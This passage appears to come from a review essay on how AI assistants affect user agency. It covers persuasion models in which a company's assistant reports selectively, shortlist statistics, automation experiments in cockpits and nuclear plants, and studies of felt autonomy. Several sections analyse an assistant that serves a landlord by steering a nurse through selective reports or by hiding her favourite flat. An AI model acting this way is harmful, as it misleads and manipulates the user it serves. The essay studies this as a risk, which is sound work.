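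The same arithmetic works for flats. Suppose a flat has a 30% chance of suiting the nurse, who rents if the chance is 50% or more. With no report she never rents, and she is right 70% of the time because the flat wouldn't have suited her. With a complete report she would rent 30% of the time and always be right.

Now suppose a letting company gets paid whenever she rents, and controls what its assistant reports. She works nights, so a flat suits her if she can sleep there during the day. The assistant reports only whether a flat is quiet at night. Every flat that is quiet by day is also quiet at night, but so are three in seven of the flats that are noisy by day, such as those next to a school. Out of 100 flats:

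- All 30 suitable flats get a good report.
- So do 30 of the 70 unsuitable ones (70 × 3/7 = 30).
- The other 40 unsuitable flats get a bad report.

Of the 60 flats with a good report, half suit her. That just meets her standard, so she rents 60% of the time. She makes the right choice for 70 of the 100 flats: she rents 30 suitable ones and turns down 40 unsuitable ones. She would also be right 70% of the time with no report, so the report changes only the kind of mistake she makes, from missing 30 suitable flats to renting 30 unsuitable ones.

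If she minded renting a noisy flat more than missing a quiet one, she would set a higher standard, and the company would get less. With a standard of 75%, the assistant could include only 10 unsuitable flats among the 30 suitable ones, and she would rent 40% of the time. She would still gain nothing on average, because the company would again choose a report that only just persuaded her.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this to many yes-or-no judgements at once, with an AI whose objective is to get as many "yes" answers as possible. In their model, the number of judgements the user gets right plus the number of times she says yes can't exceed the number of judgements plus the number of true yeses. For each flat in the nurse's case, that limit is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and both the complete report (1 + 0.3) and the selective one (0.7 + 0.6) reach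 it. Switching from the complete report to the selective one therefore increases the company's rentals by as much as it reduces her accuracy.

Yachbes and Tardos prove that the user gains nothing over having no report when the judgements are independent. If the judgements are related, the AI can't always tailor its report so finely, and the user gets some useful information. That information closes at most half the gap between what she would get right alone and a perfect score. Someone who would judge seven flats out of ten correctly alone could reach 8.5 at best.

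These results assume that the assistant commits to a reporting rule and that the user knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this fits cases such as drug trials, where researchers must register the design before they see any data. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that it also fits AI models, because a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it and users can learn how a product behaves from its past answers. They expect the assumption to weaken as agents start to carry memories between sessions. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, if the user reasons correctly, no other form of communication gives the sender more, so the company would do no better without commitment.

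That proviso matters more than the commitment. A nurse looks for a flat every few years and has little chance to work out an assistant's reporting rule. If she takes every good report to mean that the flat will suit her, the company can recommend all 100 flats. She then rents every one and is right 30% of the time, far worse than with no assistant. A rational user may gain nothing from a selective report, but on average reading it can't leave her worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that where persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality is probably part of the explanation.

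### How often the best option survives a shortlist

Aghion and Tirole's well-informed boss knows about every project, whereas a nurse with a shortlist of flats can judge only the ones on it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that in companies, too, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom outsiders court as a clue to who has real authority, and outsiders now court ChatGPT as well.

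Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, model an algorithm that imperfectly ranks *n* items and shows the top *k* to a person, who picks one. In the version they mostly use, each pair of items in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant, *q*. If *q* is 1, all rankings are equally likely, as they would be for an assistant that knew nothing about the user's tastes. A *q* closer to 0 corresponds to an assistant that knows those tastes better.

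Their model makes it easy to calculate how often the user's own best option survives. The chance that exactly *m* worse flats end up above her favourite is proportional to *q* to the power *m*. Adding up the cases from *m* = 0 to *m* = *k* − 1 gives a probability of (1 − *q*ᵏ)/(1 − *q*ⁿ) that her favourite makes the list. With no knowledge of her tastes, this becomes *k*/*n*. For 400 flats, the results are:

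| What the assistant knows of her tastes | Ranks her favourite first | List of 5 includes it | List of 20 includes it | List of 50 includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*q* = 1) | 0.25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| A little (*q* = 0.99) | 1% | 5% | 19% | 40% |
| A fair amount (*q* = 0.9) | 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| A lot (*q* = 0.8) | 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

A user can pick her favourite option from the assistant's list only when the list includes it, however carefully she chooses. A longer list helps a great deal if the assistant knows her fairly well, but only a little if it doesn't know her at all.

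Losing the best flat may not matter much. If the assistant picked five flats at random, the best of them would on average be about 67th out of 400 by her own ranking, in the top fifth. She would lose more if she wanted something rare, such as a ground-floor flat with room for a piano.

The calculation also treats the assistant's errors as random. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), which had language-model agents pick from lists of 150 items, found that using such agents makes people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. If assistants tend towards what most people like, a person with unusual tastes will lose her favourite more often than the table indicates. An assistant that serves a landlord could leave out her favourite every time. If it knew her tastes well, it could more easily remove the flats she might prefer to the landlord's.

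Shortlists can also improve decisions. Donahue and colleagues prove that when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make independent errors, a shortlist of two gives a better chance of picking the best item than either would have alone. With three flats and middling accuracy, each alone would pick the best one 67% of the time, and together they would pick it 69% of the time, because the algorithm sometimes removes a flat that the person would have wrongly preferred. The gain disappears if the person takes the algorithm's order as her starting point. In the extreme case, where she treats that order as the truth and adds her own errors to it, the figure drops to 55%, and she would do better to let the algorithm choose.

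*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,600 people played a game about fighting a forest fire. At each turn, an AI system narrowed the set of burning squares they could put water on, and they chose from those left. The system ruled out any square rated too far below the highest-rated one, and a single setting fixed how large that gap could be. At the best setting, about a tenth of the full range of ratings, players scored about 30% higher than people playing unaided and about 2% higher than the AI alone.

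Straitouri and colleagues call this setting the level of human agency, with full agency when the player may choose any burning square. By that definition, players did best with quite little agency. But they all had the same goal, to save as many trees as possible, and the AI had trained on it. A system that narrows down a list of four hundred flats has no agreed score to train on.

### When the assistant shares the user's aims

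If an assistant has exactly the user's aims, it has no reason to report selectively. It would tell the nurse about daytime noise, and she would be right every time instead of 70% of the time. Rough agreement is sometimes enough for full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who commissions research to influence a politician. He wants a more extreme policy than is best for society, but his ideal policy also depends on the facts. He does best to commission a study that reveals everything if his ideal policy moves more than half as far as the socially best one when the facts change, and to commission nothing if it moves less than half as far. In other cases, closer agreement can reduce the information he provides, because he needs less of it to persuade the politician.

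The limit on what a shortlist can contain holds even when the assistant means well, since the figures in the table come from its ignorance of the nurse's tastes, not from bad motives. A well-meaning assistant can also be wrong about which options exist. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that may misread the menu it is choosing from, and works out separately when the AI will recommend only available options and when its recommendations will match the user's preferences. An assistant that knows the nurse's tastes well may still recommend a flat that someone else has already rented.

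The formula (1 − *E*)*e* doesn't change either. The assistant still settles most outcomes when she checks little, although she now likes the results. Whether this reduces her agency depends on why their aims agree. An assistant that learns what she wants and searches for it will adjust when her wants change. One that recommends short commutes to everybody will have an α of 1 for a nurse who wants a short commute, until she decides she would rather live by the sea. Before that, α is the same for both assistants, which is a good reason to measure a person's share in an outcome more directly, as one proposal does using entropy.

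### When the user can check other sources

After a selective report, the nurse is indifferent between renting and not renting, so even a little extra information is valuable, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out about the judge. Suppose she can visit flats at noon, and that these visits reveal half of the unsuitable flats and never put her off a suitable one. She now catches 15 of the 30 unsuitable flats with a good report, and she is right 85% of the time instead of 70%.

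However, a company that expects her to visit can change its rule and give good reports to 60 unsuitable flats as well as the 30 suitable ones. Her visits catch half of the 60, so she rents the other 30 along with the suitable flats and is again right 70% of the time. Visits guarantee her more than that only if they are good enough to help her without any report. If they revealed 80% of unsuitable flats, she would be right 86% of the time using visits alone, and no report could push her below that. Her own source of information thus guarantees her a minimum level of accuracy whatever the assistant reports, but a weak source may add nothing once the assistant's developer has allowed for it.

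Several competing assistants may do more for a user than one. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs, so no single model shares the doctor's aims. If all the relevant companies take part, however, the biases cancel out and the models' average aim matches hers. Collina and colleagues prove that if some weighted average of the models' aims matches the user's, and a perfectly aligned model could have told her the best action, then she does as well as she would have with that aligned model. If the match is only approximate, she loses at most twice the error in the match.

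The proof assumes that the market has settled, so no company would gain by changing its model alone. Any one company could switch to telling the doctor everything, and the result would be the same whichever did so, because she acts on what she learns regardless of its source. Since no company would gain from that result, it would be no better by the weighted average of their aims. That average is the doctor's own aim, so she must already be doing as well as she could.

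Collina and colleagues checked whether such averages exist by having a language model rate ethical scenarios and films under 100 differently worded prompts. The best weighted combination of ratings had about 52% less error than the best single rater on the ethical scenarios, and over 70% less on the films. Simple averaging worked badly, and on films did worse than the best single rater. So a user can't get this benefit just by asking several assistants and averaging their answers. The theorem relies on her drawing the right conclusions from everything they tell her, which Collina and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

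Koralus worried that nobody would notice if assistants steered each user differently in private. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result. When providers compete for each user separately, they end up giving her full information. None can exploit the privacy of the conversation, because a rival could win the user by revealing more.

Competition can't correct a bias that all the assistants share. If every letting company's assistant earns money only when the nurse signs a lease, their preferences for particular flats may cancel out, but any weighted average of their preferences will still favour her renting. They might tell her which of two flats is quieter by day, but never that she would be better off staying in her colleague's spare room until spring.

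## Cockpit and control-room experiments that compare stages

Cockpit and control-room experiments are the oldest direct tests of whether it matters which stage of a decision a machine takes over. Most date from 1990 to 2014. Each machine did one fixed job, such as detecting ice on a wing, and none could hold a conversation. Unlike researchers who study flat-hunting, the experimenters knew the right answer, so they could have the machine give a wrong one and see whether people caught it.

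### Information or instructions

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury compared two ways of helping people identify aircraft. Some people got information about an aircraft's status, and others got a recommendation. Both helped when they were correct, but a wrong recommendation did more harm than wrong information.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots on icing, which changes how an aircraft flies in ways that a crew can hardly feel. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that crews mostly judged icing by how thick the ice looked, although thickness is a poor guide to its effect on the controls. When an airliner crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, its flight recorder had logged 96 measurements, but the crew had no access to them. Bragg and colleagues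 were developing a system to work out the effect of the ice from the behaviour of the whole aircraft.

Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status" display that described the problem, and nine had a "command" display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped, but when the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was largest with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the safer choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

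When the aid was wrong, pilots with command displays did worst, even though the displays couldn't fly the plane and pilots were free to ignore them. This counts against the idea that keeping the final choice protects the user. Pilots with status displays, which helped only with the information stage, also did worse than the unaided group. Each group had only nine pilots, so the ordering of the groups is more reliable than any estimate of the size of the gap.

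Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied how the harm from a decision aid's errors depends on how often the aid is right. Eighteen people chose targets in a simulated military command task, with one form of information automation and three forms of decision automation. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time. At 80%, its errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended decisions than when it only organised information. At 60%, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of automation. The advantage of information over recommendations therefore appeared when the aid was accurate enough for people to rely on it.

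*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) compares pilots' performance by hand, with partial automation and with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Under full automation, the pilot gave up that decision too. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and both automated conditions produced less tracking error than flying by hand. Keeping the final decision therefore improved the pilots' alertness, but this result does not show whether they would have rejected a wrongly identified target.

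### Combining eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. The machines had little in common, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. They ranked manual work as zero, and ranked one machine higher than another if it automated a stage more fully, took on a later stage, or covered more stages.

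This method can't rank some pairs of machines, such as one that does all of the analysis but suggests nothing and one that does little analysis but hints at an action. None of the 18 experiments compared two such machines, so the meta-analysis provides no evidence on how they compare. Someone choosing between an assistant that compares flats exhaustively and one that casually suggests a favourite would be choosing between these two designs.

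The team then ranked the results. Within an experiment, a condition with significantly better performance got a higher rank, and conditions that didn't differ significantly tied. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). If an experiment had three degrees of automation, and people did equally well with the lower two but better with the highest, tau would be 0.82. Averaging across experiments gave these figures:

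| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation and worse performance when the automation failed. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The researchers found no moderate degree of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

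These figures show the direction of an effect but give little information about its size. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference scores a full 1 or −1, regardless of how large it is. The team used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. Ranking also counts a real difference as zero if the experiment was too small to detect it, which probably made the averages smaller than they should be.

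### Losing track and losing skill

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in, including what the automation is doing. A pilot with poor situation awareness might not know the plane's altitude or which mode the autopilot is in. Researchers often measure it by asking operators about the system.

The evidence that automation reduces situation awareness is mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found a decline with more automation, four found no difference and two found an improvement. Li, Wickens and colleagues, who compared stages of automation for a simulated robotic arm, found the clearest trade-off between performance and awareness. Of the 18 experiments, theirs had the largest gains in ordinary performance, the largest drop in workload and the largest loss of awareness.

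The meta-analysis's measure of situation awareness is also partly circular. In some experiments, awareness was judged poor because people followed wrong advice without noticing, so poor awareness can't fully explain why people follow wrong advice.

Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed one of the standard measures of situation awareness, describes an "automation conundrum" in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. She thinks that as a system does more and does it more reliably, the people overseeing it become less likely to know the critical information and less able to take over. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model also checks a capable subordinate less, but does so as a sensible tradeoff, whereas an operator may lose track of the system without deciding to.

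The nine experiments on performance after a breakdown measured whether operators could carry on by hand when an aid they had been using for a while stopped. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing tasks that they could learn in a few hours, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. A poor result may mean only that they had stopped following what was going on. Testing Carr's worry about abilities that wither over years needs longer studies, and van Nimwegen's puzzle experiment, with its test eight months later, is closer to one.

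### A boundary between analysing and selecting

The meta-analysis's most useful claim for anyone designing an assistant is that the trouble starts when an aid goes from helping people understand a situation to helping them select an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of aid, the trade-off was much sharper. The average tau was +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

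The team explained this with the generation effect, which Carr also relies on. An operator who has to work out what to do keeps a picture of the system in mind and still has it when the machine stops, but one who only receives the answer has no such picture. The team therefore recommended keeping people at least partly involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

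The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of them, Onnasch and Manzey, were also among the four who wrote the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis team looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, which makes a chance pattern more likely. However, the −0.90 excludes the errors made by Sarter and Schroeder's pilots, because their aid gave bad information rather than stopping. Those errors also support the boundary, as do the ones that Rovira and her colleagues recorded.

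If the boundary is real, it falls where the machine starts recommending an action. In these experiments the drawbacks grew at that point, even when people could still refuse. Defenders of the final choice would put the boundary later, where the machine chooses for the person. The "approve" button in the nurse's flat search is on the wrong side of the earlier boundary. An assistant that only sets out evidence about each flat stays on the right side, so the results give some support to the evaluative design that Holmberg and colleagues describe. But pilots who had only status displays also experienced some drawbacks.

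### Nuclear operators who did not show the trade-off

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to experts doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four used military staff working outside their own speciality. With more automation, ordinary performance improved in one of the four, got worse in another and stayed the same in two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found any change.

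*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports how licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. A computer system guided the crews through each procedure, with no automation or one of three increasing degrees of it. Situation awareness rose with automation. Workload didn't change significantly, and neither did performance when a fault occurred.

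Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes an earlier experiment on the same question. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. However, the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system. In a third simulator study, from 2009, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers flagged 17 probable cases of operators losing track of what the plant was doing, but after expert review, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected deterioration hadn't appeared.

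Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection is that nobody can say how automated real work is. For an experiment in 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six control-room scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification from records of which automatic devices had been running, how often and for how long. They could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios, depending on the formula they used. They also quote an American aviation working group, which found that several airlines had written strict levels of automation into their policies, then dropped them because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit a single scale. A conversation in which a user asks an assistant for facts, then a ranking, then a draft email to a landlord would be just as hard to classify.

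### The replies

Wickens had defended the model in 2017, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts and elaborating others could make it useful to designers. When the nuclear results appeared, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant. The procedure system kept working, so one would expect more of it to help.
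- The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings of how far they had dropped out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off or rule one out.

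Wickens and colleagues also concede that the meta-analysis included few real operators in realistic settings, and they call it an open question whether the effect carries over to such operators.

Endsley agreed with every objection except the one about the valve. She considered a plant fault a fair stand-in for many failures that operators face. She added that every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews would hardly have been surprised after the first one. Attention also usually wanders when operators have competing tasks, and the crews had none. She was just as critical of the other evidence against the trade-off. One experiment had six participants and another had three in each condition, and both found non-significant trends in the direction of the lumberjack effect.

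Endsley also argues that accidents have already settled whether experts lose track of the situation outside the laboratory. In a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, crews had lost track in 58% of cases. This is good evidence that experts can lose track, but it can't show how often they do, because a list of accidents omits the flights on which a crew noticed the problem and dealt with it.

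In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections and maintained their position. They had already defended the awareness measure in their talk, arguing that it responded to changes of scenario and had worked in another experiment at the same laboratory. Other research with experts partly supports the lumberjack effect. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested experienced operators in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

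For AI advice, the objection about the valve probably matters most, whatever its merits in a power station, because a user's main risk is that the assistant itself is wrong. The nuclear crews had a sound assistant and a faulty plant, so their success shows that good help can support skilled people in an emergency, but not that they would have spotted bad help. The pilots in the icing simulator, who were also professionals, did have to deal with bad help.

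### Stage comparisons since 2025

Researchers have recently used the framework more than they have tested it. In 2025 Holmberg and colleagues applied levels of automation to AI-assisted decisions and argued, without running an experiment, that higher levels make it harder to keep people thinking. They accept that less automation doesn't guarantee an engaged user, and that high automation may be best when the stakes are low or time is short.

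Driving has attracted far more experiments. Partial automation takes over steering and speed, which mostly means carrying out decisions, while the driver has to keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, and others did not. These studies compare partial automation with manual driving, so they provide little evidence about whether automating some other stage would be safer.

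### What a fixed goal leaves out

Every experiment in this tradition gave operators a goal, so they did not have to decide what counted as a good outcome. Pilots had to land safely in ice, and nuclear crews had to follow a procedure and deal with a stuck valve. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α was 1 throughout, meaning that the machine was designed for exactly the operator's goal and could be wrong only about the facts.

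These experiments can show whether people detect a machine's errors and whether they can take back control. Both abilities matter for agency, because a user who can't tell that an assistant has failed, or can't manage without it, has little power to change the outcome. But a machine can leave both abilities intact and still systematically shift decisions towards one defensible option over others. None of these experiments could have detected that, because the experimenters treated any departure from the right answer as an error.

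The experiments also left out option generation, the stage where automation did the most damage in the nurse's search. No experiment tested what happens when a machine drops a good option from the list without telling the user. The boundary between analysis and action might not hold at this stage, because a shortlist doesn't have to recommend anything.

A pilot who stalls the plane by obeying a wrong command has made a mistake that the pilot would readily admit. Suppose instead that an assistant's comparison of flats leads a nurse to take one with a short commute when she would otherwise have chosen one by the river. She hasn't missed a fault, and she could easily take over the search again. To find out whether the assistant changed her decision, an experimenter would have to know what she would have chosen if the comparison had favoured the flat by the river.

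## Experiments on felt autonomy and the sense of agency

Psychologists have often asked people how much control they felt, because some choices, such as one between two good flats, have no right answer to check. People generally feel more autonomous when they have something left to decide, but they are poor at judging how much their decision affects the result.

Many of the questionnaires draw on self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. The reference entry *self determination theory* traces it to Deci's finding in 1971 that paying people for something they enjoy can make them less keen to do it. According to the theory, people need competence, good relationships and autonomy, which here means having choices and feeling that one's actions start with oneself. A user can feel autonomous without understanding her options or knowing where her values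 came from, so a high score on these questionnaires doesn't show that she is autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

### One option or several

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone had a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. The screen then showed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the person had seven seconds to pick one. Some participants could select any of the six, while others could select only four, two or one because a simulated AI system had greyed out the rest.

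People with one option felt less autonomous than people in any other group. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. But they decided faster and saved more drones. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in felt autonomy, meaningfulness or accuracy, and motivation was similar in all groups.

The contrast grew as people used the system. After the first round, Faas and colleagues estimated that people with one option scored about 0.3 points below the average of the other groups on a seven-point autonomy scale. By the fifth round the gap was about 0.9, and it stayed near that level. The gap in meaningfulness grew more slowly, from about 0.1 points to 0.7 by the tenth round. A researcher who surveyed people only after their first use of an assistant could miss most of both gaps.

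The gain in accuracy depended on an AI that was always correct. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. A participant left with a single option could therefore fail only by not selecting it. Faas and colleagues expect less benefit from an imperfect system, because overseers tend to follow wrong recommendations too.

The AI's perfect accuracy also limits what we can conclude from the autonomy ratings. It removed only actions that would have crashed the drone, so participants lost no options they had reason to want. By contrast, a nurse whose assistant hides 395 flats may lose the one she would have liked best. The experiment measured how people feel about losing bad options, but didn't test whether they would notice losing a good one.

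The sharp contrast between one option and several probably reflects how much each group had left to think about. With one option, people could accept it or let the drone crash, and participants across all groups deliberately rejected every action in less than 2% of decisions. With two, they had to work out which action suited the weather or the battery level, and having six only added more wrong answers. One of the two autonomy questions also asked whether the available actions were so restrictive that people could hardly make their own decisions, which nearly describes the one-option screen.

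Faas and colleagues warn that designers could give users "pseudo-choices", which make them feel autonomous but have little practical effect. For example, a rental site's sliders are pseudo-choices if the site lists one company's flats first whatever the settings.

Among participants with more than one option, those who felt more autonomous also saved more drones. Participants learnt after each round whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous. The result therefore doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions.

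### Keeping the decision, or asking for help

Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024), in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, varied who made the final decision in a training task. About 100 students checked 30 partly assembled snowshoes, six of them faulty, and finished assembling the sound ones. Some worked unaided. With partial automation, an AI system suggested whether a snowshoe had a fault and the student decided. With full automation, the system decided and the student acted on its decision.

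In an experiment by Passalacqua and colleagues, students checking snowshoes felt more autonomous with partial than with full automation, and found the task more meaningful. However, students who worked unaided didn't feel significantly more or less autonomous than either other group. The researchers suggest that checking every snowshoe alone was repetitive, while supervising the AI felt more like a responsible job. People therefore don't always feel more autonomous when they do more of the stages themselves.

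Some of the students then checked another 30 snowshoes without AI. Those who had trained with full automation detected errors less accurately than those who had trained with partial automation, who did as well as students trained unaided. In the older automation experiments, problems seemed to begin when a machine recommended an action. In this experiment, recommendations did not detectably harm skill as long as the student made the decision, which is evidence for leaving the final choice to the user.

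But the two AI systems differed in accuracy. The fully automated one was always right, whereas the partly automated one missed one of the six faults, and students knew it was only 83% reliable. So they had a good reason to inspect each snowshoe themselves, and might have learnt less if its suggestions had always been right. The reported statistics also imply that only about 33 students took the test without AI.

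In *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision-Making*, de Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede (2021) gave 423 students a logic puzzle about assigning roles and working hours to four employees, with facts supplied by a scripted chatbot. One design provided all the facts automatically, while the other let students decide when to get help by asking whether they wanted more information and what kind. Both designs helped only with gathering information and supplied the same amount of it, but felt autonomy differed by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

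Faas and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off: students with always-on support felt less autonomous but performed better. The published figures don't establish the difference in performance, because De Vreede and colleagues give no accuracy scores for the two designs. They report a model in which students who felt more autonomous got somewhat fewer answers right, after adjusting for other factors such as felt competence. Without that adjustment, the correlation between felt autonomy and accuracy was 0.03, or practically zero. The study therefore gives little reason to think that support on request leads to worse decisions.

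Explanations can also change how autonomous people feel. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made organisational decisions with AI recommendations. Those who received detailed reasons rated their autonomy slightly lower than those who received minimal explanations (3.73 against 3.84), though the effect reversed among students who were more open to new experiences. Autonomy ratings don't show whether a detailed reason helped a user catch a bad recommendation, which would increase her agency even if she felt less free, or just persuaded her more effectively.

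### Timing an action and its effect

Asking people about control makes them reflect on it, so some psychologists measure the sense of agency indirectly. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people deliberately do something with a clear effect, they perceive the action and the effect as closer together in time than they really are. Haggard called this shortening "intentional binding". With involuntary movements, the interval seems longer than it is. Researchers often measure binding by asking people to estimate the interval, and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

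Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this to flying. Thirteen people with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft supervised a simulated one and changed its heading when another plane got in the way. There were four levels of automation:

| Level | Choosing the heading | Setting it with a scroll wheel | Pressing the button to engage it |
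|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. Their estimates grew longer with each level of automation, except at the shortest delay, where the level made no significant difference. Their feeling of having caused the manoeuvre also weakened as automation increased. The two measures were strongly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.84, though each person supplied only four pairs of values.

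At the three lower levels, participants timed the interval between the same button press and the same message, and only their part in the earlier steps differed. People who only pressed the button felt less like the cause than people who had worked out the heading first. This fits the philosophical view that autonomy lies in the whole process of deciding, at least as an account of how deciding feels.

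The experiment can't show which step matters most, because each level automated everything the previous one did and added another step. The computer detected the other plane at every level, so the experiment didn't test the effect of automating detection. At the highest level, participants didn't press a button, so they started timing from a light and a sound instead.

### Agency or only causation

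Psychologists disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets Berberian and colleagues' result as showing both a weaker sense of agency and a weaker perception that the action caused the effect, but perhaps only the perceived causation changed. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) summarises the reasons to doubt that binding measures agency. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that binding also occurs when one event mechanically causes another, and later experiments found that it doesn't always differ between voluntary and passive movements.

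The evidence on choice is also mixed. Barlas and Obhi (2013) found that people showed stronger binding when they had more actions to choose from. Schwarz and colleagues (2019) found that having a choice changed people's ratings of agency but not their binding. Toida accepts that the shortening of perceived time is real, but argues it mainly concerns whether an action produced an effect. It doesn't directly show why the person chose that action.

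*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people played a simple game, where a character moved left or right to win or lose points. In one condition, participants pressed an arrow key to choose the direction. In the other, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. In both conditions, a computer voice announced the direction before the character moved.

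After adjustment for the interval's actual length, participants underestimated the time between their key press and the voice by about 40 milliseconds, but they showed no such binding between the voice and the character's movement. Neither result depended on whether the participant or the computer had picked the direction and so determined the outcome.

Participants mostly judged themselves to be the cause when they had picked a winning direction, and mostly did not when the computer had picked. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for the instructions they give should prompt them to reflect, because people may lack an instinctive feeling of agency. They caution that a simple game with a scripted computer may not predict how people feel about a personal agent that acts for them.

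### What feelings of control can establish

Didion's participants judged their influence well because they knew whether they had pressed an arrow key and could see which way the character went. People have no such check when somebody influences them before they know what they want.

In a technique called forcing, a magician guides a spectator towards a particular card while letting her feel that she picked it freely. Toida cites several experiments in which people whose choices had been steered this way still felt free. He distinguishes three things people may mean when they say a choice was theirs: that they made the decision, that they could have chosen something else, and that nobody guided them. The spectator may correctly believe that she made the decision without realizing that she was guided.

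In the drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), every available action in the tenth round led to a crash. Participants who had two, four or six options still felt more morally responsible than those who had one, and felt that they had played a larger part in causing the crash, even though the extra options gave them no more control over it. Their answers may partly reflect the earlier rounds, in which their choices did matter.

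People can also feel less control than they have. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. People may also feel less agency when they instruct an AI agent.

Feelings of control are still worth measuring because they show how people experience a system, including whether overseeing it makes their work feel pointless and whether they feel answerable for mistakes. A low score can also reveal a real problem, as it did for people who could only approve the drone's one available action. A high score is less informative, because people can feel free even when someone has steered their choice or when none of their options would change the outcome.

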